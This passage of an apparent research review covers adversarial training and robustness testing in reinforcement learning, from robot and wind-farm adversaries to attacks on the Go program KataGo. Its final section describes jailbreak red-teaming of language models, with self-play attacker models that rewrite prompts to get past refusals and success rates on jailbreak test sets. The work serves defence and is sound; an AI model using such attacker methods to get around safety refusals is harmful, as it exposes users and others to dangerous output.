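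Vinitsky and colleagues call their method RAP, for robustness via adversary populations. It starts with n adversaries that differ only in their random initial parameters. At the start of each episode, the program picks one at random, each with equal probability. That adversary adds its own action to the agent's, but its maximum force is a quarter of the agent's. After each batch of episodes, the agent learns from every episode, and each adversary learns only from the episodes it took part in.

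The method does not reward the adversaries for being different. Vinitsky and colleagues expect them to diverge anyway, because an agent that has learned to cancel one attack is vulnerable to another. In the wind example, however, if all the adversaries started on the north side, they would all gain by moving south. Only random differences between them would make some move sooner than others.

To test for overfitting, the researchers trained agents with different random seeds and then swapped the adversaries between runs. Agents trained against one adversary had a high return against their own adversary and a far lower one against those from other runs. Agents trained against three did about equally well against their own adversaries and those from other runs. The paper acknowledges that the adversaries in the groups of three might simply have been weaker, so the researchers also tested the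 agents under altered physics.

The researchers used three simulated robots and ten seeds per method. The validation tests varied the robot's torso mass and overall friction, and the researchers also used these tests to choose training settings. The final tests set the friction of different body parts to opposite ends of the range, in eight combinations. The researchers deliberately gave domain randomisation an advantage by training its policies directly on the validation ranges. The table shows mean returns.

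| Robot and test | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, validation | 1,182 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 | 2,662 |
| Hopper, final | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-cheetah, validation | 5,659 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 | 3,864 |
| Half-cheetah, final | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant, validation | 6,336 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 | 6,743 |
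| Ant, final | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

On Hopper, a single adversary slightly lowered the validation return, while three raised it by 73%. In the final tests, three adversaries came within 3% of domain randomisation without the designer having to say which physical parameters might change. On Ant, five adversaries and one gave practically the same result in the final tests. These figures are averages over test conditions, so they don't show which method does best in the worst case.

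Pinto and colleagues reported clearer benefits from one adversary. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the results differ because the adversary in the earlier study applied forces to carefully chosen parts of the robot.

### Why domain randomisation failed on one robot

Domain randomisation did worse on the half-cheetah than training with no disturbance, even in the conditions it had trained on. Friction ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 times the normal value. The agent learned to run well on slippery ground but lost much more performance elsewhere. When Vinitsky and colleagues changed the range to 0.5–1.5 times normal, domain randomisation became the most robust method.

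They blame the focus on average return and, in part, optimisation difficulties. The optimisation difficulties must account for most of the loss, because the agent trained without disturbances averaged 5,659 over the validation range. An agent that maximised its average over the same range would have scored at least that much, but the randomly trained agent scored 3,864. As with the coloured backgrounds in Slaoui and colleagues' experiments, it seems to have missed a policy that would have scored better on its own objective.

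The agents trained against adversaries did not have this problem because their adversaries did not alter friction. This helps when the designer can't tell a good friction range from a bad one, but the designer still has to choose the adversary's maximum force.

### When more adversaries stop helping

Vinitsky and colleagues tried up to eleven adversaries on Hopper. Final test returns rose as the number of adversaries increased to three, then generally declined. They kept total simulation constant, so with eleven adversaries, each learned from about an eleventh of the episodes. They suggest that the agent then spends much of its time beating undertrained opponents, but they didn't test this by giving larger populations more data.

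They also leave open why the population helps. It may approximate a mixed strategy, as in the wind example, or it may just make it more likely that at least one adversary becomes strong. One could test this by giving a single adversary a random number at the start of each episode, so that it could learn to blow from the north when the number is high and from the south when it is low. If that worked as well as a population, the population's benefit would come from the mixture.

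### Latest adversary, archive or co-learner?

RAP's adversaries all keep learning, so the agent never meets their earlier versions again. An alternative is to store adversaries once they are trained and reuse them later. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (Quick, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of choosing the opponent.

They simulated two turbines, one behind the other. A turbine leaves slower air in its wake, so turning the front one slightly away from the wind can raise the total output by steering its wake past the one behind. The controller's reward was the farm's power relative to that of turbines that face the wind. The adversary falsified the readings of wind speed, wind direction, turbine angle and power, within fixed limits. It could change each error by at most a tenth of its limit every ten seconds. A separate controller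 trained on ordinary noise, which combined a constant random bias with independent random errors.

The three methods were:

- **Latest adversary.** Each new controller trained only against the most recent adversary, which had itself trained against the previous controller. The study calls this an arms race.
- **Archive.** Each new controller trained against all earlier adversaries and the ordinary noise, with one drawn uniformly for each episode.
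- **Co-learner.** The controller and one adversary learned at the same time.

Quick and colleagues then took the strongest controller and adversary from each method and tested them against each other. The controller from the arms race produced 7.9% more power than the baseline in its worst case, while the noise-trained controller produced 39% less. In one attack, the adversary made the rear turbine's output appear to be zero, and the noise-trained controller responded with angles so extreme that they would probably have broken a real turbine.

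The round-by-round results are less favourable to training on only the latest opponent than this result is. Controllers from the arms race repeatedly lost skills they had learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The sixth-round controller did badly under ordinary noise, and the ninth-round controller did badly with accurate sensors. Controllers trained on the archive did best in both conditions in nearly every round, although they too lost the ability to handle accurate sensors after round eight. Keeping ordinary noise in the archive probably helped, but uniform sampling gives each stored opponent a smaller share of the episodes as the archive grows.

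The adversaries also forgot. Later ones from the arms race and the archive method were worse than the first ones at confusing a conventional controller, which calculates turbine angles from a model of the wakes. By design, false readings could at worst make this controller behave like the baseline, so even without adversarial training its worst case was close to zero, far better than −39%. The winning controller outperformed this simpler safeguard by about 8 percentage points.

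Quick and colleagues trained a series of controllers whose quality rose and fell, and chose the seventh for its average result against the adversaries they had trained. Stopping at round six or nine would have produced a much worse controller. Stored adversaries are therefore useful for selecting a controller even if it never trains against them. The final comparison used the strongest adversary from each method instead of training a new one against the winner, so a new adversary might push the result below +7.9%. Within the arms race, adversaries consistently beat the controllers they had trained against.

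The arms race and archive methods also collected data from six simulations in parallel, while the co-learning method used one. In the co-learning method, the adversary came to dominate the controller, which could be due to either the method or the narrower data. Quick and colleagues warn that results vary greatly between training seeds and that other seeds would almost certainly give different results. All their evaluations used the same five wind conditions. The study gives good evidence that ordinary noise can fail to produce dangerous sensor errors, but it can't establish that the latest adversary is a better training partner than an archive.

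### How games research weights past opponents

Researchers who train programs to play games have studied the same choice between one opponent and a population for decades. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* shows that several established methods differ only in how often the next policy trains against each opponent found so far.

| Method | Opponents in training | Closest wind-farm method |
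|---|---|---|
| Iterated best response | The most recent finished one | Latest adversary |
| Independent learning | The one that is still learning | Co-learner |
| Fictitious play | All past ones, equally often | Archive |
| Double oracle | Past ones, weighted by an equilibrium | None |

Rock-paper-scissors shows the effect of these weights. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. If the first player always plays rock, iterated best response produces paper, then scissors, then rock again, and repeats this cycle forever.

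In fictitious play, the second policy is also paper. The third faces rock and paper half the time each. Paper earns ½ on average, scissors 0 and rock −½, so the method produces paper a second time. Scissors earns as much as paper only once paper makes up two thirds of the archive. The mixture converges to the equilibrium of one third each, and fictitious play converges to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, but much of the training repeats strategies already found.

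The double oracle method computes an equilibrium among the strategies found so far, then adds the strategy that does best against it. In rock-paper-scissors, if the method has found only rock and paper, the equilibrium is to play paper every time, so it adds scissors. With all three, the equilibrium is to play each one third of the time. No new strategy beats that, so the search ends. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to 2003 research on robust planning, which treated the planner's uncertainty as an opponent. The method always reaches an equilibrium in a finite game, but in some games it needs exponentially many rounds.

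Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) extend the double oracle to games too large for exact calculation. One round goes as follows:

1. Run every stored agent policy against every stored adversary and record the average returns in a table.
2. Calculate a mixture for each side from the table, such as its equilibrium.
3. Freeze the adversary's mixture and train a new agent policy by reinforcement learning, drawing one opponent from the mixture for each episode.
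4. Do the same for the adversary, then add both new policies to the store.

Old opponents can return whenever they become dangerous again, which limits forgetting.

But an equilibrium often gives some stored opponents no weight, so the new policy never practises against them and may become easy for them to beat. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* therefore gives every opponent a minimum probability. In its laser-tag game, the 34% loss with unfamiliar partners was on the smallest map, and the loss on the largest was 72%. A parallel version of PSRO with ten levels of policies cut those losses to 5.5% and 15%. On the largest map, three levels gave a loss of 25% and five gave 16%, so here too most of the benefit came from the first few levels.

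The mixture can also matter after training. Playing only the newest policy instead of the whole mixture raised the loss from 5.5% to 15% on the smallest map, but lowered it slightly on the largest. Fictitious play's guarantee covers only the average of all the policies. The wind-farm study's archive method produces a single controller from the latest round, so the guarantee wouldn't apply to it even with perfect training.

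Weighting opponents by equilibrium doesn't always give the least exploitable result either. In a small version of poker, PSRO at first improved faster than a neural version of fictitious play, but fictitious play ended with lower exploitability, though PSRO earned more against weak fixed opponents.

### Steady disturbances in robot control

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, applied PSRO to five simulated robots. Their method, GRAD, uses an adversary whose disturbance can change by only about a fifth of its maximum from one step to the next, so it tends to keep pushing the same way. This adversary was more effective than one without the limit against an existing robust agent, which tended to fall to one side.

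GRAD's average return under slowly changing attacks on observations was 45% higher than the best earlier method's. Some of the earlier agents had never trained on such attacks, which favours GRAD. In a fairer test, where the adversary altered both observations and actions, Liang and colleagues compared GRAD with a single agent and adversary trained in turns, using the same slowly changing attacks. GRAD still did at least 10% better on every robot, and 30% better on several. The team trained new adversaries against the finished agents and reported the median of ten training runs, so this is some of the better evidence that stored opponents help in control as well as in games.

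GRAD provably converges to an approximate equilibrium when there are finitely many actions, but this proof doesn't cover the robots because their actions are continuous forces. GRAD can also take several rounds of training both sides, which Liang and colleagues call its main limitation when computing power is scarce.

### Opponents whose only job is to find weaknesses

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that even fictitious play was not enough to produce a strong player of StarCraft II, a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight with incomplete information. If every stored opponent is trained to beat everyone, it gains little from developing a trick that works only against the current agent. A human player preparing for a tournament might ask a friend to keep trying such a trick.

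Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained a league with three kinds of player. Main agents have to beat everyone. They play past opponents in proportion to how often those opponents beat them, so they meet one that wins 60% of its games against them six times as often as one that wins 10%. They also sometimes play another current main agent. Main exploiters play only against the current main agents and look for their flaws. League exploiters look for weaknesses that the whole league shares. The program periodically resets both kinds of exploiter to their starting point so that they look for new weaknesses instead of continuing to exploit old ones.

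After 44 days of training, AlphaStar's main agents ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. Their opponents didn't know they were facing AlphaStar, so the ranking doesn't show how well it would have done against people who played it repeatedly to find its weaknesses. In smaller experiments, plain self-play produced strong players that were more likely to lose to their own earlier versions.

The league contained twelve learning agents, each using 32 specialised chips, and stored almost 900 players. *TStarBot-X* (2020) built a smaller league with one main agent and four exploiters. The main agent kept improving, but the league's strategies were much less varied.

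In robust control, every adversary is already an exploiter, because its reward is the agent's loss. Robust control could adopt the league's resets and its extra practice against stored adversaries that still hurt the agent's performance. RAP has neither, and the wind-farm archive sampled its adversaries uniformly.

### What a larger population costs an attacker

In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) measured how much harder training against a population makes it for a new attacker to beat the finished agent. This is a stricter test than swapping adversaries between runs, because the attacker trains against that agent. They also trained every opponent for as many steps as the agent, which removed the shortage of data that may have limited RAP. With a population of n opponents, the total number of training steps was therefore n + 1 times the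 agent's own.

In a two-player version of laser tag, a new attacker needed fewer than 15 million steps of training on average to beat an agent trained by self-play for 25 million steps. Training the agent against larger populations, from 20 to 80 opponents, generally raised the number of steps the attacker needed. With 80 opponents that number almost doubled, but the defender had to do 81 times as much training. Czempin and Gleave think this can be worthwhile if the defender has far more computing power or can limit how often an attacker plays against the agent.

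When Czempin and Gleave let attackers train for 50 million steps, the attackers eventually beat the population-trained agents on average. Against the self-play agents, the attackers' average performance declined after about 20 million steps, so the self-play agents looked more robust by the end. Czempin and Gleave suggest that training an attacker against self-play agents is less stable. Some self-play agents were hard to beat and others easy, while population training gave more consistent results.

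In the second game, one player had to find a target while the other, who knew where it was, tried to mislead it. Training the first player against two opponents made it much more robust than self-play did, and using 4, 8 or 16 brought no clear further gain. Each opponent had full training, so a lack of data can't explain why the gains stopped. Czempin and Gleave point out that this game has only a handful of broad strategies, while laser tag has many variations. The useful size of a population may depend more on the number of distinct ways to attack than on how complicated the environment looks.

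### Keeping several policies for the agent

The methods so far give the training adversary several policies but mostly deploy a single policy for the agent, which has to compromise. In the wind example, standing upright earns 0 in either wind, although leaning the right way would earn 1. If the wind stayed the same from one episode to the next, an agent with several policies could try them and see which works, so it would not have to settle for 0.

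Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, train a small set of policies for this purpose. They start with one and repeatedly add another that does better than all the existing ones against some attacker, not necessarily the most harmful one possible. A policy is redundant if it never beats the best mixture of the others.

After deployment, the agent picks one policy at random for each episode and adjusts the probabilities according to the results. Policy i has probability proportional to

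exp(η · Gᵢ),

where η sets the speed of adjustment and Gᵢ is an estimate of the total return the policy would have earned so far. Whenever the agent uses policy i, it adds the episode's return, divided by the probability of having chosen that policy, to Gᵢ. The division makes up for the episodes in which it used other policies.

With K policies, T episodes of H steps and a reward between 0 and 1 per step, the average shortfall from the best policy in the set is at most

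2H · √(K log K / T).

For five policies and 800 episodes, this is about 0.2H, or 20% of the highest possible return. The guarantee holds even if the attacker changes between episodes, but it weakens as the set of policies grows. A set that is too small may contain no good response to some attacks. Liu and colleagues prove that in one problem with only two states and two actions, a set needs 2ᴴ policies even to be nearly optimal, which is over a million for 20 steps.

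The simulated robots needed far fewer policies. The table compares a set of five with WocaR and alternating training, which each deploy a single policy. Each cell shows the mean return without attacks, then the lowest mean return across four kinds of attack on observations.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating adversary | 3,449 / 1,529 | 4,178 / 2,248 | 6,289 / 3,840 | 5,469 / 2,986 |
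| WocaR | 3,616 / 2,390 | 4,156 / 2,722 | 6,032 / 4,269 | 5,596 / 3,164 |
| Five policies | 3,652 / 2,526 | 6,319 / 5,803 | 7,095 / 4,411 | 5,769 / 4,312 |

The set of policies did best on both measures on all four robots, and three policies were enough to beat the earlier methods under the strongest attack. The worst-case gains on Hopper and HalfCheetah were small compared with the variation between episodes. On Walker2d, the return without attacks was well above the 4,662 that ordinary training achieved in the BARPO experiments. Switching policies can't easily explain that, so better training of the individual policies may account for some of the improvement. Training took about twice as long as it did for the earlier methods.

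In further tests on Ant, the attacker switched on and off during deployment, either regularly or at random. The adaptive agent again had a higher average return than agents with a single policy.

Adapting takes time, which limits where the method is useful. The agent needed up to 800 episodes to identify its best policy, and it must measure its return after each one. A robot that breaks when it falls can't go through hundreds of trials. Song (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Curricular Learning*, compares a library of policies to the backup control modes that take over when an aircraft leaves its normal operating limits. Such a backup has to work the first time, so the system needs a way to recognise the danger before it affects the return.

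## How should robustness be tested after training?

An agent may score highly in training only because its adversary was weak. Comparing two agents by their training scores is even less reliable, because each faced a different adversary. Testing each agent against adversaries from other training runs, as Vinitsky and colleagues did, can reveal overfitting, but those adversaries learned to beat other agents. A harder test is to stop the agent from learning and train new adversaries against it.

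### The test, step by step

A thorough version goes as follows:

1. Freeze the agent. Nobody should use the results of the later steps to pick a better version of it.
2. Measure its return with no adversary, then its average return over a stated range of random disturbances.
3. Train new adversaries to lower its return. Vary their starting points, their learning settings and the kind of disturbance, and train each one until it stops improving.
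4. Run the strongest adversaries again on fresh episodes. The lowest of many noisy scores is partly bad luck, so the first measurement tends to overstate the damage.
5. Repeat all this for agents trained with other random seeds. Report the nominal, average and worst-case returns with their spread, and how much computing power the adversaries used.

Freezing the agent makes it part of the adversary's environment, so a standard algorithm can search for a best response to it. Freezing is also realistic. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Policies* that developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining can't introduce new faults.

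Testing an agent against newly trained adversaries can prove that it has a weakness but not that it has none, because these adversaries may also learn badly. The damage they do is therefore a lower bound on the agent's exploitability.

### Opponents that win by falling over

Gleave and colleagues applied this test to simulated humanoid robots that had learned contests such as sumo and penalty shootouts by playing against each other. The adversary could only move its own body, whereas most earlier attacks on such agents had altered the agents' observations directly. The agents had trained for at least 680 million time steps against earlier versions of their opponents, and each adversary trained for 20 million, less than 3% as many.

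In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. An ordinary blocker won 47% of games. The new adversary won 86%. It stayed on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. When Gleave and colleagues hid the adversary's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games, so the adversary had been winning through what the runner saw. Hiding the opponent made the runner do worse against the ordinary blocker, which then won 78% of games.

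Simpler tests would have missed this weakness. In the same game, an opponent that moved at random and one that didn't move at all each won less than 1% of the time. Testers should also include existing opponents, because against two of the three sumo agents, these won more often than the newly trained adversary.

Gleave and colleagues then retrained the runner against its adversary, whose win rate fell from 87% to about 10%, but the runner forgot how to play against the ordinary blocker. Mixing both opponents in training mostly prevented this, although the ordinary blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. Against either retrained runner, a new adversary won at least as often as the first one had before retraining, this time by tripping the runner. Since the new adversary had to make physical contact, Gleave and colleagues thought more rounds of retraining might eventually give broader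 protection.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

The humanoid robots were not especially skilled, so a better agent might not have had this weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo learns by playing against itself. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations, and it plays better with more search. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines.

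The adversary trained only on games against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions and then stronger ones. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the reply, but had no access to the network's weights. The first successful adversary caused KataGo to end the game too early. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training took 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's.

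Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and repeated the attack. The second adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then overlook that the ring was about to be captured. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it was trained with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Even when KataGo used 10 million search visits per move, the adversary won 72% of games.

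This adversary beats KataGo but loses easily to amateurs, even though KataGo beats the best professionals. KataGo's strength against normal opponents was therefore a poor guide to its worst-case performance. The attack also worked on other Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out themselves.

### Defences that stop the attacks they know

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already begun, starts some self-play games from known attack positions (0.08% of games at first, and later a few tenths of a percent). The second was nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. The third was a new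 Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's network design caused the vulnerability.

The first two defences worked against the attacks used in training. The program trained on known positions never lost to the original adversary. In the repeated rounds, each version of the program soon beat the latest adversary more than 95% of the time at 256 visits. The table shows how the defended programs did against adversaries they had not trained on.

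| Defence | New adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known positions, December 2023 | New kind of attack | 512 | 91% |
| Known positions, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Known positions, May 2024 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring attack, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Ring attack, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds | Ring attack, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
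| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Attacks beat all of the defences, and each took less compute than the program it beat. The new kind of attack took 6% as much, the separately trained adversary less than 5%, and the adversary from the last round 26%. The defences did make attacks harder. The original adversary had won 97% of games against undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits. The figures don't show which of the first two defences is better, because the adversaries differed in their training and starting points.

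Someone testing the nine-round program with only the separately trained adversary would have concluded that more search made the program safe. The adversary from the last round won ten times as often as that one when the program used 16 times as much search. During the rounds, three of the nine adversaries also did poorly against the programs they were meant to beat, which made those programs look robust. The last adversary beat all three programs, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training.

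In a comment on *Beyond the Board: Exploring AI Robustness Through Go*, KataGo's developer explains why the defences generalise so poorly. Ring positions vary in size, in what lies inside the ring, and in how the surrounding groups threaten each other, so there are very many combinations. These positions rarely come up in self-play, which leaves KataGo with many separate blind spots. An adversary finds one or two of them more or less by chance and gains nothing by finding others, so training against it fixes only the ones it found.

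Covering the rest would take many more attacks, and finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as the defence did in the nine rounds. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for faster ways to generate varied attacks, or using population methods such as PSRO. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes another option, MADRID, which searches for diverse situations in which an agent does badly, without training an attacker.

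Later evidence on Go is thinner. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tests a new network design against the ring adversary from 2022, but resistance to a known attack is weak evidence of resistance to a new one. A much stronger KataGo network was released in April 2026, so the win rates from 2024 may no longer apply. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 after receiving a two-stone head start, as 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). A month later the former champion Ke Jie said that people can beat the best programs without a head start, and even after giving them nine stones, by playing chaotic moves that look like a beginner's. His remarks, reported by 三言财经 in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), suggest that the weakness remains, but he gave no win rates.

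The same pattern appears outside Go. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attacked a neural network that helps correct errors in quantum computers. Adversarial training cut successful attacks on the network's main weak point from 36,610 to 1,339, but a new attacker trained from scratch then found a different weak point that accounted for most of its successes. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that in the fighting game Street Fighter, newly trained opponents beat the agents from every method tested more than half the time.

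### How many adversaries are enough?

Training a Go adversary can take hundreds of days of processor time, which limits how many researchers can train one. Simulated robots allow much larger tests. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) tested each agent against 2,328 learned attackers, compared with roughly 30 to 200 in earlier work.

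All of these attackers falsify the agent's observations within a fixed range, in one of three ways:

- **Robust SARSA** learns to estimate the return from each action, then looks for the false observation that leads the agent to the action with the lowest estimate.
- **SA-RL** uses reinforcement learning to choose the false observation directly.
- **PA-AD** learns which action would do the most harm, then calculates a false observation that pushes the agent towards it.

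Andam and colleagues varied learning rates and other settings for each method. Their lists give 776 combinations, each used with three random seeds.

One study tested 432 settings of the PA-AD attack against six defences to see whether one set of attackers could be used to test every agent. The strongest 5% of settings, about 22, differed greatly from one defence to another. An attacker tuned against one agent may therefore be harmless to another, making the second agent look robust.

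Small tests can miss serious weaknesses. Suppose 1% of settings produce an attacker that finds a serious weakness. A tester who tries 30 settings at random has a 26% chance of including at least one such setting. The chance rises to 87% with 200 settings and to over 99.9% with 776.

The table shows returns without attacks, followed by the lowest return under any attacker.

| Training | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
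|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| Radial | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| Alternating, SA-RL adversary | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| Alternating, PA-AD adversary | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| WocaR | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

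Advis is Andam and colleagues' own method, and it had the best worst-case return on all three robots without training an adversary. Like Radial, it calculates how far any allowed false observation could shift the agent's action probabilities. It then reweights ordinary training episodes to estimate the return the agent would have received under attack. The trade-off was a lower nominal return on Hopper and Walker2d.

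In Liu and colleagues' earlier tests, WocaR had higher worst-case returns than alternating training on all three of these robots, including 4,269 on HalfCheetah. In these results, it had the lowest worst-case return on all three, below both alternating methods, although it had the highest nominal return on two. The larger set of attackers may have exposed weaknesses that the earlier tests missed. But Andam and colleagues also rewrote the software for every method, trained all the agents for 2 million steps, and left out a smoothness penalty that earlier papers had added to other methods. Running the original agents against the larger set of attackers would show how much each change mattered, but this is difficult because the saved agents only work with old versions of the simulator.

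Two choices may also make the worst cases look better than they are. Andam and colleagues picked each method's final training settings by its results against the same full set of attackers used for the reported scores. They also summarised each attack by the interquartile mean, which drops the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring quarters of episodes, so a robot that fell in a fifth of its episodes could score as if it never fell.

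Averaging over attackers can hide catastrophic failures. When Andam and colleagues ranked five agents under 432 attacks, both the mean and the median put an agent with catastrophic failures ahead of one with none. They recommend reporting the minimum and the CVaR over attackers, which is the average return under the strongest few percent of attackers. On Walker2d, Advis did better than the smoothness penalty under the strongest 2% of attackers, but worse when they included more. If a real attacker can try many settings and keep the best, the minimum is the relevant figure, and the CVaR indicates how hard a damaging attack is to find.

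Testing all six methods took about 8,300 processor-hours per robot, or about 36 minutes per attacker. Random search approximates the full search in less processor time. In a trial with Robust SARSA, trying up to 56 randomly chosen settings produced attacks that came close to the strongest one from the full search but never beat it.

### Test conditions can favour one kind of training

The choice of attack can also determine which method scores highest. On Walker2d, the agent that had trained against PA-AD scored 3,737 under PA-AD attacks, slightly more than Advis's 3,620. A test with only that attack would have ranked it first. Under Robust SARSA attacks, it scored 1,624, about half of Advis's 3,190. Training against an attack doesn't always help this much. On HalfCheetah, the agent trained against an SA-RL adversary did worst under SA-RL.

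Random tests similarly favour agents trained on random disturbances, and they can badly understate the worst case. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary removed some of the moves available to agents that had learned card games by self-play. The adversary was 2.2 times as effective as random removal in a small version of poker with 50 states, and 4.8 times as effective in a version with 5,531 states. A larger game has more situations in which a random disturbance does little, so the gap between random and targeted tests may be wider still in realistic tasks.

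Even a very large test can resemble training too closely. KataGo's training site estimates the strength of its networks from more than 2 million rating games, all between KataGo networks. The site warns that this might slightly inflate the ratings. Such games measure progress in ordinary play, but they would almost never produce the ring positions that defeated KataGo.

Shared benchmarks make it harder for researchers to choose conditions that suit their own method. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robust Gymnasium* that researchers often test robust agents in one-off environments that may be overfitted to the proposed algorithm. Their benchmark has more than 60 tasks, including some with walking robots, robot hands and teams of agents. Users can disturb the observations, rewards, actions or environment, at random or with an adversary, and choose how often to do so.

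Researchers can apply a disturbance in both training and testing, or in testing only. The first option shows how well an agent learns to handle a disturbance it trained with, and the second shows how well it copes with a new one. On HalfCheetah, the returns of standard algorithms fell quickly as random noise increased, especially when the noise appeared only in testing.

One of the benchmark's adversaries is a language model that reads the current state and reward and chooses a false observation. On the four-legged Ant, it lowered returns more than uniform noise from the same range did. But it doesn't train against the agent, so it can't replace the new adversaries in step 3. Any fixed list of disturbances has the same limitation, and designers can prepare for it once it is public.

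A test should also go beyond the training range. Failures inside the range show that training missed something it was supposed to cover. Outside it, no method promises anything, but the results show how suddenly performance breaks down. Andam and colleagues trained their Hopper agents for false observations of up to 0.075 and tested them with Robust SARSA at three limits:

| Training | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.1 |
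|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty | 1,366 | 1,363 | 1,079 |
| Radial | 1,004 | 859 | 820 |
| Advis | 2,006 | 1,613 | 1,116 |

Advis led the smoothness penalty by 640 points when disturbances were below the training limit, by 250 at the limit and by only 37 above it. On Walker2d, doubling the disturbance limit from its training value of 0.05 cut Advis's return from 3,190 to 910, while Radial's fell only from 543 to 476. Advis still scored higher, but most of its advantage depended on the designer guessing the size of the disturbance correctly.

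## Do the same patterns appear when language models face trained attackers?

For a language model, the disturbance is text. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and some users look for wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get around the refusal. The defender is the model under attack, and the attacker is whatever writes the prompts. A fixed adversary is an unchanging list of harmful prompts, a random one samples or rewords prompts, and an adaptive one is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to get past the current defender. Another model, the judge, usually decides whether an answer was harmful.

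In direct comparisons, attacks succeeded least often on models trained against adaptive attackers. But training against an attacker that reworded prompts without learning gave most of the same protection, and how the judge scored answers mattered more than whether the attacker learned.

### A list of prompts or an attacker that learns

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) provides the comparison with a fixed list. In its method, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a plain request to make a harmful one harder to spot or a harmless one look suspicious, and the defender answers the rewritten request. The model reasons before writing in both roles, but neither role sees the other's reasoning. The attacker gets a higher reward when the defender gives a harmful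 answer or refuses a harmless request.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. The first three columns give the percentage of disguised harmful prompts that succeeded in three public test sets. The fourth gives the percentage of disguised harmless requests that the model refused, and the fifth gives its win rate against GPT-4o in general conversation. "Ordinary examples" means that the model also trained on answers that its original version wrote.

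| Training | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless refused | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.9 | 74.2 | 21.7 | 0.8 | 36.9 |
| Fixed prompts | 9.4 | 51.4 | 12.2 | 1.7 | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 5.4 | 27.2 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 21.0 |
| Fixed prompts, ordinary examples | 12.2 | 50.5 | 10.4 | 1.2 | 35.5 |
| Self-play, ordinary examples | 8.0 | 37.2 | 10.6 | 3.1 | 38.1 |

When training included no ordinary examples, self-play roughly halved attack success on WildJailbreak compared with fixed prompts, while refusals of harmless requests rose by about three percentage points. Both methods made the model much worse at conversation. Adding ordinary examples fixed this, much as undisturbed data restored nominal performance in the robot experiments, but it also reduced the safety gain, and self-play no longer outperformed fixed prompts on DAN.

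The model trained on fixed prompts quickly reached near-perfect harmlessness in training but then did worse on unfamiliar attacks. Liu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, the same weakness that defenders trained against scripted attackers showed in network defence. Part of self-play's gain could come from extra practice or variety rather than from the attacker adapting, because self-play also used 50% more training samples and kept exposing the defender to new wordings.

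### Most of the benefit without a learning attacker

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) describe AdvGame, a method that trains an attacker and a defender at the same time as separate models. They tested a version in which they trained the attacker only to produce rewrites in the right format, not to make them succeed. This attacker still generates new wordings but does not adapt to the defender's weaknesses, so it is close to a random adversary.

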